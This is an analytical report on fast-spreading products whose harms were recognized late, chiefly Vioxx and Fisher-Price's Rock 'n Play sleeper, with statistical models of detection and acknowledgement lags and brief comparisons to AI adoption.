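# Rapidly diffused technologies whose harms were recognized late

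## What counts as fast exposure and late recognition

Some products reach millions of people within a few years of their release and are only later found to injure some of them. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx from 1999 to 2004 and withdrew it after a trial found that patients taking it had a higher risk of heart attack and stroke than patients on a placebo. Fisher-Price sold an inclined infant sleeper, the Rock 'n Play, for almost ten years before recalling it in 2019, and by then dozens of babies had died in it. Social media may be another example, though its harms are harder to measure and the companies dispute them. Specialists in drug and product safety have long studied such cases, and some people who work on artificial intelligence now do too, because chatbots have also reached a very large number of people quickly.

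In each case, a product reached millions of people within a few years, and we ask how long it took for somebody to detect its harms, for the maker or a regulator to acknowledge them, and for the harms to shrink.

### Dates and lags

Exposure is the number of people using a product multiplied by how long they use it, usually measured in person-years. Two million people using a product for six months and one million using it for a year both amount to one million person-years. Sales alone are a poor substitute because they include products that nobody uses.

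A signal is evidence that a product may cause a harm, strong enough to call for investigation but not yet proof. *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D.* (2004) uses the word this way in testimony to the US Senate for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. Kweder testified that the trial that led to Vioxx's withdrawal supported a "previous signal" from an earlier trial and some studies of patient records.

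The time after release is divided into three consecutive lags. The detection lag runs from release to the first documented signal of harm. The acknowledgement lag runs from that signal until the maker or a regulator publicly acknowledges the harm. The reduction lag runs from acknowledgement to a measured fall in exposure or injury.

The detectable date is the earliest date at which the data that existed at the time would have crossed a stated threshold if someone had analyzed them. An analyst works it out afterwards, and it need not match the date of any event. Requiring near-certainty that the pattern is not due to chance gives a later date than requiring a strong suspicion. The gap between the detectable date and the first signal is the time lost because nobody analyzed the data.

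To illustrate the differences, suppose a company sells a sleep mask that shines a soft light through closed eyelids, and the light slowly damages the retina.

| Date | Event | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| January 2010 | The company releases the mask | Start of the count |
| June 2012 | Insurance claims already contain twice the usual rate of retinal damage among owners, but nobody compares them | Detectable date |
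| March 2014 | An eye clinic writes to the regulator about six patients with the same damage, all of them mask users | Detection lag: 4 years 2 months |
| September 2017 | The company accepts that the mask causes the damage and stops selling it | Acknowledgement lag: 3 years 6 months |
| September 2019 | A survey finds that the number of people wearing the mask has halved | Reduction lag: 2 years |

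The whole affair lasts nine years and eight months, but that total is little help in preventing similar delays because it combines different problems. If an insurer had compared the claims in June 2012, the signal would have come 21 months sooner. The same comparison might not have shortened the three and a half years of argument that followed the clinic's letter, when the evidence was available and the company would not accept it. In the last two years, the problem is reaching mask owners who have heard nothing. Another product could take just as long with a signal in its first year and eight years of denial, and a regulator would need quite different powers to deal with it.

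Latency, the time between a person's exposure and the injury it causes, complicates both ends of this timeline. If the light takes two years to cause damage, no monitoring system can detect that damage in the first year. Users who stopped wearing the mask in September 2019 could also still turn up at clinics in 2021, when exposure would have fallen but injuries would not. A reduction lag is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it was measured by exposure or by injuries.

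Real cases do not have such clear dates. For *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (House Committee on Oversight and Reform, 2021), congressional staff reviewed company documents on the Rock 'n Play, which held a baby on its back at a thirty-degree angle. Fisher-Price released it in October 2009. In June 2010, the Australian consumer regulator told the company by email that promoting it for sleep conflicted with accepted practice. In December 2012, the company received a report that a 15-week-old had died in one. The detection lag is eight months if the Australian email counts as the first signal, but more than three years if the first signal has to be a reported death. Either choice is defensible. The regulator was applying general knowledge about infant sleep and had no injury to point to, while the death report concerned a single baby whose autopsy found no specific cause. A detection lag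 is therefore useful only when quoted with the event chosen as its end point.

Acknowledgement has the same problem. Fisher-Price recalled the sleeper in April 2019, but two years later CBS News' *Fisher-Price "ignored critical warnings" about infant sleeper* reported that the company still maintained the product "was safe when used in accordance with its instructions and warnings." Because a maker may never acknowledge a harm, the definition also counts acknowledgement by a regulator.

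### Forecasting from past cases

Using the lags in old cases to make a prediction requires a reference class and a base rate. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman explains both in *Beware the ‘inside view’* with a story from the 1970s, when he assembled a team in Israel to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year of work, each member privately wrote down how long the rest would take, and the guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox replied that about 40 percent had never finished, and that the others had all taken between seven and ten years. He rated his own team slightly below average compared with those, and the book took another eight years.

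The other textbook teams were the reference class, a set of past cases judged similar enough to a new case to forecast from. The base rate is how often, or how fast, an outcome occurred within that class. Here, 40 percent of the teams failed, and those that succeeded took seven to ten years. Fox already knew these facts but still guessed about two years, because the team was reasoning from its own plan and first chapters. Kahneman and Amos Tversky later named that habit the inside view, and named forecasting from similar cases the outside view.

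Collins, in *The outside view*, quotes a forecasting method that Dan Lovallo and Kahneman published in 2003. The forecaster picks a class of comparable past cases, finds out how their outcomes were distributed, and then decides where the new case belongs in that distribution. In a hypothetical example, a forecaster has records for twenty widely used products that proved harmful, and in six of them the maker or a regulator took more than five years to acknowledge the harm after the first signal. The base rate of such a delay is 30 percent, which becomes the starting estimate for a new product with a fresh signal against it. Kahneman would call this the baseline prediction. The forecaster then adjusts it for the particulars of the case. The estimate might fall to 20 percent if the regulator can order the product off the shelves on its own authority, or rise to 45 percent if the maker controls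 all the data.

Kahneman cautions that the outside view's close forecast in the textbook story was "surely a fluke," and that the general argument for the outside view holds only if the forecaster has chosen the right reference class. People disagree about which class is right for AI. Transport is the usual comparison because flying became extremely safe once investigators studied each crash and airlines shared their data. Higgins (2025), in *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety*, presents that record as a model for AI companies. Others compare AI to mass-market products such as medicines, whose harms can go undetected in testing and then reach scattered individuals at home. For that reason, *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on delusions among chatbot users, recommends adapting the British scheme for reporting suspected drug reactions.

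### Which cases qualify

This report uses three conditions to decide which technologies count as cases of fast exposure and late recognition. Without them, the list would fill up with whatever scandals come to mind.

The product must have come into wide use within about five years of its launch. This excludes cigarettes, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer, et al., 2025) uses as one of its comparisons for AI. People took a long time to recognize tobacco's enormous harm, but smoking spread over decades, and a society has more chances to notice the harms of a product that spreads slowly.

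The maker or a regulator must later have accepted the harm, or it must have been seriously litigated. Without a test like this, every false alarm would count as a harm with an endless acknowledgement lag. Counting litigated harms brings in social media, where the companies still contest the claims against them. It also means that some harms in the class are less certain than others.

Finally, records must establish the dates. These records are usually available because someone with legal power demanded them. The Australian email about the Rock 'n Play was private, and the public knows its date because a congressional committee obtained thousands of pages from manufacturers.

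These conditions bias the sample, mostly through the last two. Courts and legislatures investigate most thoroughly where recognition came late. A company that notices a fault in the first month and quietly corrects it leaves no hearing transcript or archive, so its case is excluded and the average lag comes out too long. Products whose harms nobody has yet discovered are also missing, and including them would raise the average. Fox's answer was useful to Kahneman's team because it included the groups that had given up; an expert who remembered only finished textbooks would have put the failure rate at zero. Picking cases because recognition was late is the same kind of mistake. Such cases can show how long recognition may take and where the delay occurred, but not what share of new products turn out to be harmful or what lag to expect from a product picked at random.

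Bommasani and colleagues caution more generally that no two episodes of technological change are entirely parallel. They also decline to infer from the conduct of tobacco and oil companies that AI companies have the same motives. That seems right, but the dates of release, signal and acknowledgement can still be compared if each term means the same thing in every case.

### Speed of adoption before AI

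Vioxx spread quickly even by the standards of a successful drug. It was one of the COX-2 inhibitors, a new class of painkillers that promised less damage to the stomach than older anti-inflammatory drugs. According to Pink Sheet's *COX-2 inhibitors top 20 mil. scripts*, a trade report using figures from the data firm IMS Health, Vioxx had 4.6 million prescriptions in 1999 after a launch in May. Its rival Celebrex, on sale since January, had 16.6 million. The new drugs became the usual choice in about two years. *National Trends in Cyclooxygenase-2 Inhibitor Use Since Market Release*, which uses national surveys of American doctors' offices and hospital clinics, reports their share of visits where a doctor prescribed either a COX-2 inhibitor or an older anti-inflammatory. That share was 35 percent in 1999, 55 percent in 2000 and 61 percent in 2001 and 2002.

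Merck withdrew Vioxx on September 30, 2004, five years and four months after approval. By then, doctors had prescribed it to more than 80 million patients, a figure that Kravitz (2006), in *Author's Reply*, takes from the cardiologist Eric Topol. Kweder testified that the safety data before approval had covered about 5,000 patients on the drug and had not shown an increased risk of heart attack or stroke. For each of those patients, about 16,000 were later prescribed the drug. Kravitz blames some of the speed on television advertising aimed at patients, and argues that a two-year ban on such advertising for new drugs would have given safety monitoring a chance to catch up. Slower uptake would have exposed fewer people to the drug even if the harm had taken just as long to detect.

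The Rock 'n Play sleeper is a smaller case. Fisher-Price sold about 4.7 million of them between October 2009 and April 2019, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform, after testing the product at home with 62 infants. Annual revenue grew from roughly $10 million in 2011 to $35 million worldwide in 2017, so probably fewer than 2.5 million were sold in the first five years. That is still wide use for a product that only parents of small babies have reason to buy, but the sleeper meets the five-year condition by a smaller margin than Vioxx does.

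Online platforms can reach far more people. Facebook (2012) reported 955 million monthly active users as of June 30, 2012, up 29 percent from a year earlier, which implies a gain of about 215 million. How fast it spread depends on which release date is used. Facebook began in February 2004 as a site for Harvard students and opened to the general public in September 2006. It had close to a billion users in under six years from the public opening.

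Averaged over their time on the market, these figures come to about 41,000 sleepers and 1.2 million new Vioxx patients a month. Facebook added about 18 million users a month in the year to June 2012. Each sleeper had to be manufactured and shipped, and each Vioxx patient needed a prescription, while a new Facebook user needed only an internet connection and a few minutes.

None of these counts measures exposure. Many of the 80 million Vioxx patients may have taken it for a few days of acute pain, while others took it daily for years. A family may use one sleeper for several children, or stop using it after a week. Such differences can determine whether a product appears safe. In April 2018 Fisher-Price presented an analysis to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the US regulator for household goods, in which the risk of death was lower in the Rock 'n Play than in cribs and bassinets.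 The commission's staff rejected it, in part because it relied on sales figures for cribs. Because parents hand cribs down and buy them secondhand, far more babies slept in cribs than the sales figures suggested, and the death rate in cribs was correspondingly lower than Fisher-Price had calculated.

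## How harm accumulates before it is noticed

Companies test most products on far fewer people than later use them, as Fisher-Price did with the Rock 'n Play (62 infants) and Merck with Vioxx (about 5,000 patients). Tests of this size can reveal an injury that affects one user in ten, but usually miss one that affects one in twenty thousand. If ten million people use the product, the rarer injury will affect about 500 of them.

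### The rule of three

Suppose a company tries a product on n people and none of them comes to harm. If the true injury rate is p, each person escapes with probability 1 − p, and all n escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A harmful product can therefore pass the test by luck. The highest rate that could plausibly do so is usually taken to be the one that makes this probability 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

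*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact solution, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When p is small, this is approximately 3/n. Taking natural logarithms of both sides of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so np ≈ 3.

Under the rule of three, if 300 people use a product without injury, the true injury rate could still be as high as one in a hundred. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of the rule when many were reporting no deaths from new endoscopic operations. For the 62 infants in the Rock 'n Play, the true rate could be as high as about 5 percent, even if nothing went wrong in any of the homes.

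The result is an upper limit on the risk and a poor estimate of the actual risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes using it to compare treatments, and also criticizes combining several such limits, which compounds the overestimate. A drug with no injuries among 100 patients has a limit ten times as high as a drug with none among 1,000 because fewer people have tried it, and it may well be the safer drug.

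### What drug trials can rule out

The European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995) sets out a standard, shared by regulators in Europe, the United States and Japan, for testing drugs that people take for more than six months for non-life-threatening conditions. A company should test such a drug on about 1,500 people, with 300 to 600 taking it for six months and 100 for a year. If none of those 100 has a serious reaction, regulators can be reasonably sure, by the rule of three, that at most 3 percent of patients would have one within a year. The guideline does not require trials to characterize reactions that affect fewer than one patient in a thousand.

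Many drugs are approved after fewer than 1,000 people have taken them. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) counted everyone who had received at least one dose of each of 498 medicines before the European Union approved them between 2011 and 2023. The count was below 1,000 for about half of the medicines. The median was 333 people for drugs against rare diseases and 1,787 for the rest. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* (Zhang, Puthumana and colleagues, 2020) looked only at pivotal trials, the ones on which an approval mainly rests. In 2015–2017 these trials had a median of 816 patients for each approved use, of whom about 523 took the new drug.

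| Test | People given the product | Highest injury rate consistent with no injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rock 'n Play home test | 62 | 1 in 21 |
| Guideline, patients treated for a year | 100 | 1 in 33 |
| EU drugs for rare diseases, median | 333 | 1 in 111 |
| US pivotal trials, median per approved use | 523 | 1 in 174 |
| Guideline, all patients | 1,500 | 1 in 500 |
| Other EU drugs, median | 1,787 | 1 in 596 |
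| Vioxx before approval | about 5,000 | 1 in 1,667 |

The last column is too optimistic for any injury that takes longer to appear than the test lasted, because testing more people for the same length of time would not reveal it. The median pivotal trial in 2015–2017 ran for 24 weeks, and only 46 percent of approved uses had at least one trial of six months or more. Bouwman and colleagues describe an extreme case, Picato, a gel for the skin condition actinic keratosis. Its developer had tested it on 1,165 people, none of whom used it for more than three days. Regulators approved it in 2012, and it left the market in 2020 after studies linked it to skin cancer.

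Bouwman and colleagues also report that the share of long-term drugs falling short of the guideline rose from 20 percent in 2000–2010 to 46 percent in 2011–2023. This rise is probably an artifact of how the two counts handled missing figures. Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues made the earlier count in *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (2013) and assumed that drugs with missing figures complied. The later count includes such drugs as failures, and 57 of its 154 drugs had no usable six-month figure. By the earlier method, about 19 percent of the newer drugs would fall short, much the same as before.

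Larger trials would help, but they soon become impractical. To rule out an injury rate of one in ten thousand, a company would need 30,000 patients with no cases, about 17 times the European median for ordinary drugs. Duijnhoven and colleagues want companies to follow at least 1,000 patients long term, but they accept that bigger trials delay useful medicines. The FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) acknowledges that some risks will appear only once tens of thousands or even millions of patients use a drug.

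### Adoption speed and delay

Since some harms will come to light only in use, the number of injuries depends on how fast people take up the product and how long the maker and regulators take to respond. Suppose a product gains a new users a year, all of whom keep using it, and causes r injuries per person-year beyond those that would have happened anyway. After t years it has a·t users. The number grew steadily from zero, so its average was a·t/2, and multiplying that by t years gives an exposure of a·t²/2 person-years. The injuries so far are

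r·a·t²/2

Doubling the time on the market quadruples the injuries, because there are twice as many users and the average user has been exposed for twice as long.

Suppose a product causes one extra injury a year for every thousand users. Somebody notices the harm at the 500th injury, and the maker or a regulator then takes three more years to stop people using the product. If the product gains a million users a year, the 500th injury comes after one year. Use stops at the end of year four, after 0.001 × 1,000,000 × 4²/2 = 8,000 injuries. If it gains ten million users a year, the 500th injury comes after 0.32 years, or just under four months, and use stops at 3.32 years, after about 55,000 injuries.

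Harm was detected after 500 injuries in both cases, but eight months sooner for the product that was adopted faster. The extra injuries from that product occurred during the three-year delay before the regulator acted, when it had far more users. If the regulator acted after a fixed number of injuries instead of a fixed number of years, adoption speed would not affect the total. To limit the faster product to 8,000 injuries, the regulator would have to act within about 11 months of detection.

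The model exaggerates the effect of speed for products with a limited market. If only four million people will ever want the product, the slower version still causes 8,000 injuries by the time anyone acts. The faster version runs out of new users after about five months and causes about 12,500. Most of the difference between 8,000 and 55,000 therefore comes from reaching more people, and the rest from reaching them sooner.

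If each injury appears two years after the exposure that caused it, detection is also delayed by two years. Meanwhile, users keep accumulating injuries that have yet to appear.

| | 1 million new users a year | 10 million new users a year |
|---|---|---|
| **No latency** | | |
| Time to detection | 1 year | 0.32 years |
| Injuries caused by detection | 500 | 500 |
| Injuries caused by the time of action | 8,000 | 55,000 |
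| **Two-year latency** | | |
| Time to detection | 3 years | 2.32 years |
| Injuries caused by detection, visible or not | 4,500 | 27,000 |
| Injuries caused by the time of action, visible or not | 18,000 | 141,000 |

When injuries take time to appear, fast adoption increases the harm even if the regulator acts at once. By the time the 500th injury appears, the faster product has already caused about 27,000, and nearly all of the people affected still feel well. Three years later, 55,000 injuries are visible, as before, but another 86,000 will appear even if the product is withdrawn.

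Economists have used similar models to argue about how quickly society should adopt AI. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that harms come to light only through use, so wider adoption reveals them sooner. This can favor fast adoption. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and has a 40 percent chance of also doing damage of 3 in each. Full adoption in the first period has an expected value of 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2, but it also reveals whether the technology is harmful. Society can then drop a harmful technology, and there is a 60 percent chance that the technology is harmless and brings another 1 in the second period. If that period is discounted by a tenth, its expected value is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The total is 0.34, so full adoption is worthwhile despite the expected loss in the first period.

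This depends on being able to drop the technology promptly. If nobody can reverse adoption, the second period has the same expected value as the first, the total is −0.38, and society would do better not to adopt. Gans accepts that irreversibility can justify caution. A long acknowledgement lag has a similar effect, because even a technology that society could abandon keeps doing damage until somebody decides to abandon it. Fisher-Price could have stopped selling the Rock 'n Play at any time, but sold it for more than six years after receiving the December 2012 death report.

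Unlike Gans, Acemoglu and Lensman conclude in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) that adoption should be gradual, because in their model society learns about risks as time passes, however many people use the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) allows for learning from both use and the passage of time, and notes that some side effects become visible only after enough time has passed. It proposes a cap on how far a company can expand a technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The paper proves that this cap gives the best guaranteed outcome when the regulator does not know what the company is learning privately, but the proof assumes that expansion is irreversible. Which kind of learning matters more depends on the harm. A month of use by a million people may reveal a rare immediate reaction, but it cannot reveal a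 cancer that takes five years to develop.

### Injuries that also happen to nonusers

Unlike the injuries described so far, most are not recognizable as caused by the product. People who have never taken a painkiller also have heart attacks, so to link a painkiller to heart attacks, an analyst has to show that users have more of them than the background rate predicts.

Suppose nonusers suffer b injuries per person-year and users suffer RR times as many, where RR is the relative risk. Over T person-years of use, a harmless product would see about bT injuries, and the harmful one has an excess of bT(RR − 1). Chance alone typically moves a count of separate events up or down by about its square root, here √(bT). The excess stands out once it is z times as large as that:

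bT(RR − 1) = z√(bT)

Dividing both sides by √(bT) and squaring gives the exposure needed:

T = z²/(b(RR − 1)²)

A common choice is z = 3, a threshold that a harmless product would exceed by chance about once in 700 tries. With a background rate of 0.01, or one injury a year per hundred people, and a relative risk of 1.4, the formula gives 5,625 person-years. Over that exposure, an analyst would expect about 56 injuries from the background rate and find about 79. For a relative risk of 1.05, the formula gives 360,000 person-years, and the analyst would expect 3,600 injuries and find 3,780. The increase in risk is an eighth as large, so it takes 64 times the exposure to detect.

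A typical drug program falls well short of either figure. If all 1,787 people in the median European program took the drug for half a year, which is generous, they would supply about 890 person-years, only enough to reveal a doubling of the risk. A real trial needs even more people, because the number of injuries in its comparison group also varies by chance. For example, an analysis of earlier trials linked the drug rosiglitazone to an estimated 43 percent increase in the odds of a heart attack. Duijnhoven and colleagues calculate that, with about 36 heart attacks per 10,000 patients in the control group, a trial would have needed some 30,000 patients in each arm to detect that increase.

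After release, a popular product soon accumulates the 360,000 person-years of exposure that the formula requires to detect even a 5 percent increase in a common injury. This takes about ten months at a million new users a year, and just over three months at ten million. Actual detection can take much longer because the formula assumes that users and nonusers are otherwise alike, that the analyst knows the background rate, and that someone is counting the injuries.

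People who use a product usually differ from those who don't, and confounding occurs when some other factor affects both who uses the product and who suffers the injury. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) gives an example with COX-2 inhibitors such as Vioxx. Doctors tended to prescribe them to patients who were already at risk of stomach bleeding, so the drugs could appear to cause bleeding that would have happened anyway. Collecting more data does not remove this bias. If a product's users are 5 percent more prone to an injury for unrelated reasons, 360,000 person-years of data will make a harmless product appear harmful. Hammad and colleagues warn that unmeasured confounding is an especially plausible explanation for small effects. A relative risk of 1.4 is harder to attribute to confounding than one of 1.05, regardless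 of how many people were studied.

An error in the background rate can have the same effect. If the true rate is 0.0105 and the analyst uses 0.01, the analyst will see a 5 percent excess that does not exist. Overstating the rate can hide a real injury, as when Fisher-Price compared its sleeper with cribs and overstated the death rate in cribs.

Often nobody is counting the injuries. If doctors record only one injury in ten, among users and nonusers alike, the effective background rate falls to a tenth and the analyst needs ten times the exposure to detect the harm. If nobody links the injuries to a list of who used the product, no amount of exposure is enough. An analyst who has the data and checks it every month will get more false alarms than one who checks once, so drug-safety programs use sequential tests to account for the repeated checks.

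### Types of harm

Classifying harms by what makes them hard to see is more useful for detection than classifying them by cause, which is how pharmacologists usually classify drug reactions. *Insight into Risk Factors, Pharmacogenetics/Genomics, and Management of Adverse Drug Reactions*, for example, describes a scheme in which type A reactions exaggerate the drug's normal effect and type B reactions are unrelated to the dose.

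Some harms are rare and distinctive. Almost nobody suffers them without the product, so a few cases are enough to raise suspicion. KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals* mentions the psoriasis drug Raptiva, which came off the market because it raised the risk of a rare, fatal brain infection. The rule of three explains why trials miss such harms. Once a product is in wide use, a doctor who sees one strange case may report it, and Duijnhoven and colleagues regard voluntary reports as a workable way to find such harms.

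Heart attacks happen suddenly, at a known time, and usually leave a hospital record. But because they are common, a doctor whose patient has one while taking a new painkiller has little reason to suspect the drug. The extra cases become visible only when someone compares large groups, and the background-rate formula gives the amount of exposure this comparison needs. A widely used product reaches that amount quickly, so how long the harm goes undetected depends mostly on whether anyone makes the comparison.

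Other harms are common and gradual, such as low mood or poor sleep that worsens over months. These have no clear onset and many possible causes, and people who already feel low may use the product more. Researchers may have many person-years of data from millions of users and still disagree about whether a small difference is real, as they do about social media, mainly because of confounding.

Delayed harms appear long after the exposure that caused them, and common ones are especially hard to trace. Skin cancer has many causes besides Picato, and a patient who used the gel for three days might not connect it with a tumor years later. An analyst would need records of who used it, kept long enough to match with later diagnoses.

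## Vioxx from approval to withdrawal

In 2000, a trial designed to study Vioxx's effects on the stomach produced the first strong evidence that the drug could cause heart attacks, but Merck kept selling it until 2004. Most of the dispute since then has been about what Merck and regulators could have known during those four years.

### Why Vioxx sold, and the early worry about clots

Older anti-inflammatory drugs, such as ibuprofen and naproxen, block the enzymes COX-1 and COX-2. COX-2 contributes to the pain and swelling of arthritis. COX-1 helps protect the stomach, so blocking it can cause ulcers and bleeding. *Comparison of upper gastrointestinal toxicity of rofecoxib and naproxen* (2000) reports that 2 to 4 percent of patients have such complications each year. Rofecoxib, the active ingredient of Vioxx, acts mainly on COX-2 and was expected to give similar relief with less damage. Vioxx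 eventually earned Merck more than $2.5 billion a year, according to Berman (2021), and made up about a tenth of all anti-inflammatory prescriptions in England in 2003.

The same selectivity gave scientists a reason to worry about the heart, which Langton, Hankey and Eikelboom (2004) explain in *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)*. Platelets use COX-1 to make thromboxane, which promotes clotting and narrows blood vessels. Vessel walls use COX-2 to make prostacyclin, which has the opposite effects. Older drugs reduce both substances, but rofecoxib reduces only prostacyclin, so it might tip the balance toward clots.

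Researchers had known since the mid-1990s that Vioxx lowered prostacyclin, and MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?* dates concern about the drug's cardiovascular risk to the late 1990s, while it was still in development. But the theory was inconclusive, because COX-2 is also active in the plaques of diseased arteries, where blocking it might reduce inflammation and even prevent heart attacks. The trials before approval had shown no increase in risk, and the FDA approved the drug on May 21, 1999.

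### VIGOR and the naproxen explanation

Merck then ran a larger trial, VIGOR, to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach. It enrolled 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Half took 50 milligrams of Vioxx a day, twice the highest dose recommended for long-term use, and half took naproxen. After a median of nine months, the Vioxx group had about half as many serious stomach complications. But the published paper also reported 17 heart attacks in the Vioxx group (0.4 percent of patients) and 4 in the naproxen group (0.1 percent). It left out three more in the Vioxx group. With those included, the Vioxx group had 20, five times as many as the naproxen group.

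According to CBS News' *Timeline Of Vioxx-Related Events*, Merck gave the results to the FDA in June 2000 and attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. This explanation was plausible because naproxen, like aspirin, makes platelets less likely to clump together. VIGOR could not test it because the trial had no placebo group. It could show that patients did worse on Vioxx than on naproxen, but not whether they did worse on Vioxx than on a placebo.

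The size of the difference was a reason to doubt that naproxen accounted for all of it, because naproxen would have had to prevent 80 percent of heart attacks to do so.

In August 2001, Mukherjee and two coauthors (2001) used placebo groups from other trials because VIGOR had none. Patients on Vioxx in VIGOR had heart attacks at a rate of 0.74 percent a year, compared with 0.52 percent among people on placebo in trials of heart-attack prevention. This suggested that Vioxx was harmful. But the naproxen group's four heart attacks amounted to only about 0.17 percent a year, well below the placebo rate, which is what Merck's explanation would predict. The comparison was weak evidence either way because it compared patients with rheumatoid arthritis, who tend to have a higher risk of heart disease, with people from quite different trials. Mukherjee asked for a new trial to measure the risk.

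Regulators in Australia and elsewhere accepted the naproxen explanation, according to Langton and colleagues. The FDA objected to how Merck used it in promotion, warning the company in September 2001 that its campaign "minimizes the potentially serious cardiovascular findings" of VIGOR. The agency added the VIGOR results to the drug's label in April 2002 but did not require a trial designed to measure heart risk. The European Medicines Agency reviewed the whole class of drugs and concluded in November 2003 that their benefits outweighed their risks, but advised caution for patients with a history of heart problems.

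### APPROVe and the withdrawal

The trial that ended the argument was also about something else. Merck hoped to sell Vioxx for preventing polyps in the colon, and between February 2000 and November 2001 the APPROVe trial enrolled 2,586 people who had already had one removed. They took either 25 milligrams of Vioxx or a placebo every day for up to three years. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005), in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, reported the results for heart attacks, strokes and other events involving blood clots:

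| | Vioxx | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,287 | 1,299 |
| Patient-years of follow-up | 3,059 | 3,327 |
| Patients with a confirmed event | 46 | 26 |
| Events per 100 patient-years | 1.50 | 0.78 |
| Heart attacks | 21 | 9 |
| Deaths from any cause | 10 | 10 |

The relative risk was 1.92, and values from 1.19 to 3.11 were reasonably compatible with the data (the 95 percent confidence interval). Naproxen could not explain the difference, because the comparison was with placebo. An outside safety board, which had reviewed the data periodically without a formal rule for when to stop the trial, recommended ending it about two months early. On September 7, 2004, Merck faxed a letter to Australian doctors to reassure them that Vioxx was safe for the heart. It contacted the FDA on September 27 and withdrew the drug worldwide on September 30.

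Merck maintained that the risk appeared only after 18 months of use. Event rates in the two APPROVe groups were similar until then, but Bresalier and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the data, and a trial with so few early events could easily miss an early risk. Other evidence suggests that the risk began sooner. For example, in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) found a higher risk among British patients who had taken Vioxx continuously for more than three months. The timing affects any count of the injured, because many patients took the drug for less than 18 months.

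Some specialists think Merck should have kept selling Vioxx. Harlan Krumholz, a cardiologist who had testified against Merck on behalf of patients, told The Pharmaceutical Journal (*Still feeling the Vioxx pain*, 2014) that he would have preferred the company to release all its data and let patients weigh the risk against the pain relief.

### What earlier trials could have shown

Most Vioxx trials were too small to reveal an increase in heart attacks on their own. A meta-analysis combines them by comparing the drug and control groups within each trial and then averaging the results, with more weight on trials that had more events. A cumulative meta-analysis adds the trials in the order their results became available and recalculates the average each time, so it can show when the increase became detectable.

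Jüni and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, did this for trials in patients with arthritis and back pain. They dated each trial by when its safety data first reached the FDA, a major conference or a journal. Before VIGOR, the trials had recorded 16 heart attacks among 5,193 patients and showed no sign of a difference in risk. VIGOR brought the total to 40 heart attacks, and smaller trials brought it to 52 among 20,742 patients by the end of 2000, when the relative risk was 2.30. Jüni and colleagues concluded that Merck should have withdrawn Vioxx several years earlier.

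One objection is that this result depends on the naproxen comparison, since VIGOR supplied 24 of the 52 heart attacks. When Jüni and colleagues split the trials by what the control group took, the relative risk was 2.93 against naproxen, 1.55 against other anti-inflammatory drugs and 1.04 against placebo. They replied that these differences could be due to chance (P = 0.41), which is true, but with so few heart attacks the test would probably have missed a real difference. The confidence interval for the placebo comparison ran from 0.34 to 3.12, so the true effect could have been anything from cutting the risk by about two-thirds to tripling it.

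Their second reply is stronger. They combined 11 studies of patient records and found that people on naproxen had about 14 percent fewer heart attacks. If that is right, a harmless drug compared with naproxen would show a relative risk of 1/0.86, or about 1.16, far below the 2.93 in the combined trials and the fivefold difference in VIGOR. By the end of 2000, the trials had made it likely that Vioxx was harmful, but they had not shown harm in a direct comparison with placebo.

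Joseph Ross and colleagues (2009) avoided the naproxen question by pooling only placebo-controlled trials. They had data on individual patients, some of it from unpublished trials disclosed in lawsuits. HealthDay reports that 21 of the 30 trials were complete by December 2000. The table compares the results of Ross and colleagues with those of Jüni and colleagues. P is the probability of a difference at least this large if Vioxx had no effect.

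| Data available by | Analysis | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2000 | Jüni, all control groups | 2.30 (1.22–4.33) | 0.010 |
| December 2000 | Ross, placebo only | 2.18 (0.93–5.81) | 0.07 |
| June 2001 | Ross, placebo only | 1.35 (1.00–1.96) | 0.05 |
| End of 2001 | Jüni, all control groups | 2.24 (1.24–4.02) | 0.007 |
| April 2002 | Ross, placebo only | 1.39 (1.07–1.80) | 0.02 |
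| September 2004 | Ross, placebo only | 1.43 (1.16–1.76) | below 0.001 |

Jüni and colleagues counted heart attacks, while Ross and colleagues counted deaths from any cause and all clot-related events that the trial doctors reported, whether or not a committee had confirmed them. A broad outcome includes more events, but many of them have nothing to do with the drug. The June 2001 result is also borderline, and checking the data repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. The later results make chance an unlikely explanation, but an analyst in June 2001 would not have had them.

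Merck called the study's methods flawed and its conclusions wrong, and MDedge notes that all the authors had worked as consultants for people suing the company. In November 2004, Merck's chief executive had told the Senate that until APPROVe the combined trials had shown no difference in confirmed heart events between Vioxx and placebo (Medical Xpress, 2009). His account differs from the study's partly because Ross and colleagues also counted unconfirmed events. Outsiders could not have settled the matter at the time, because 36 percent of the patients in placebo-controlled trials before APPROVe were in trials that Merck had not published.

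### Dating the lags

| Lag | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
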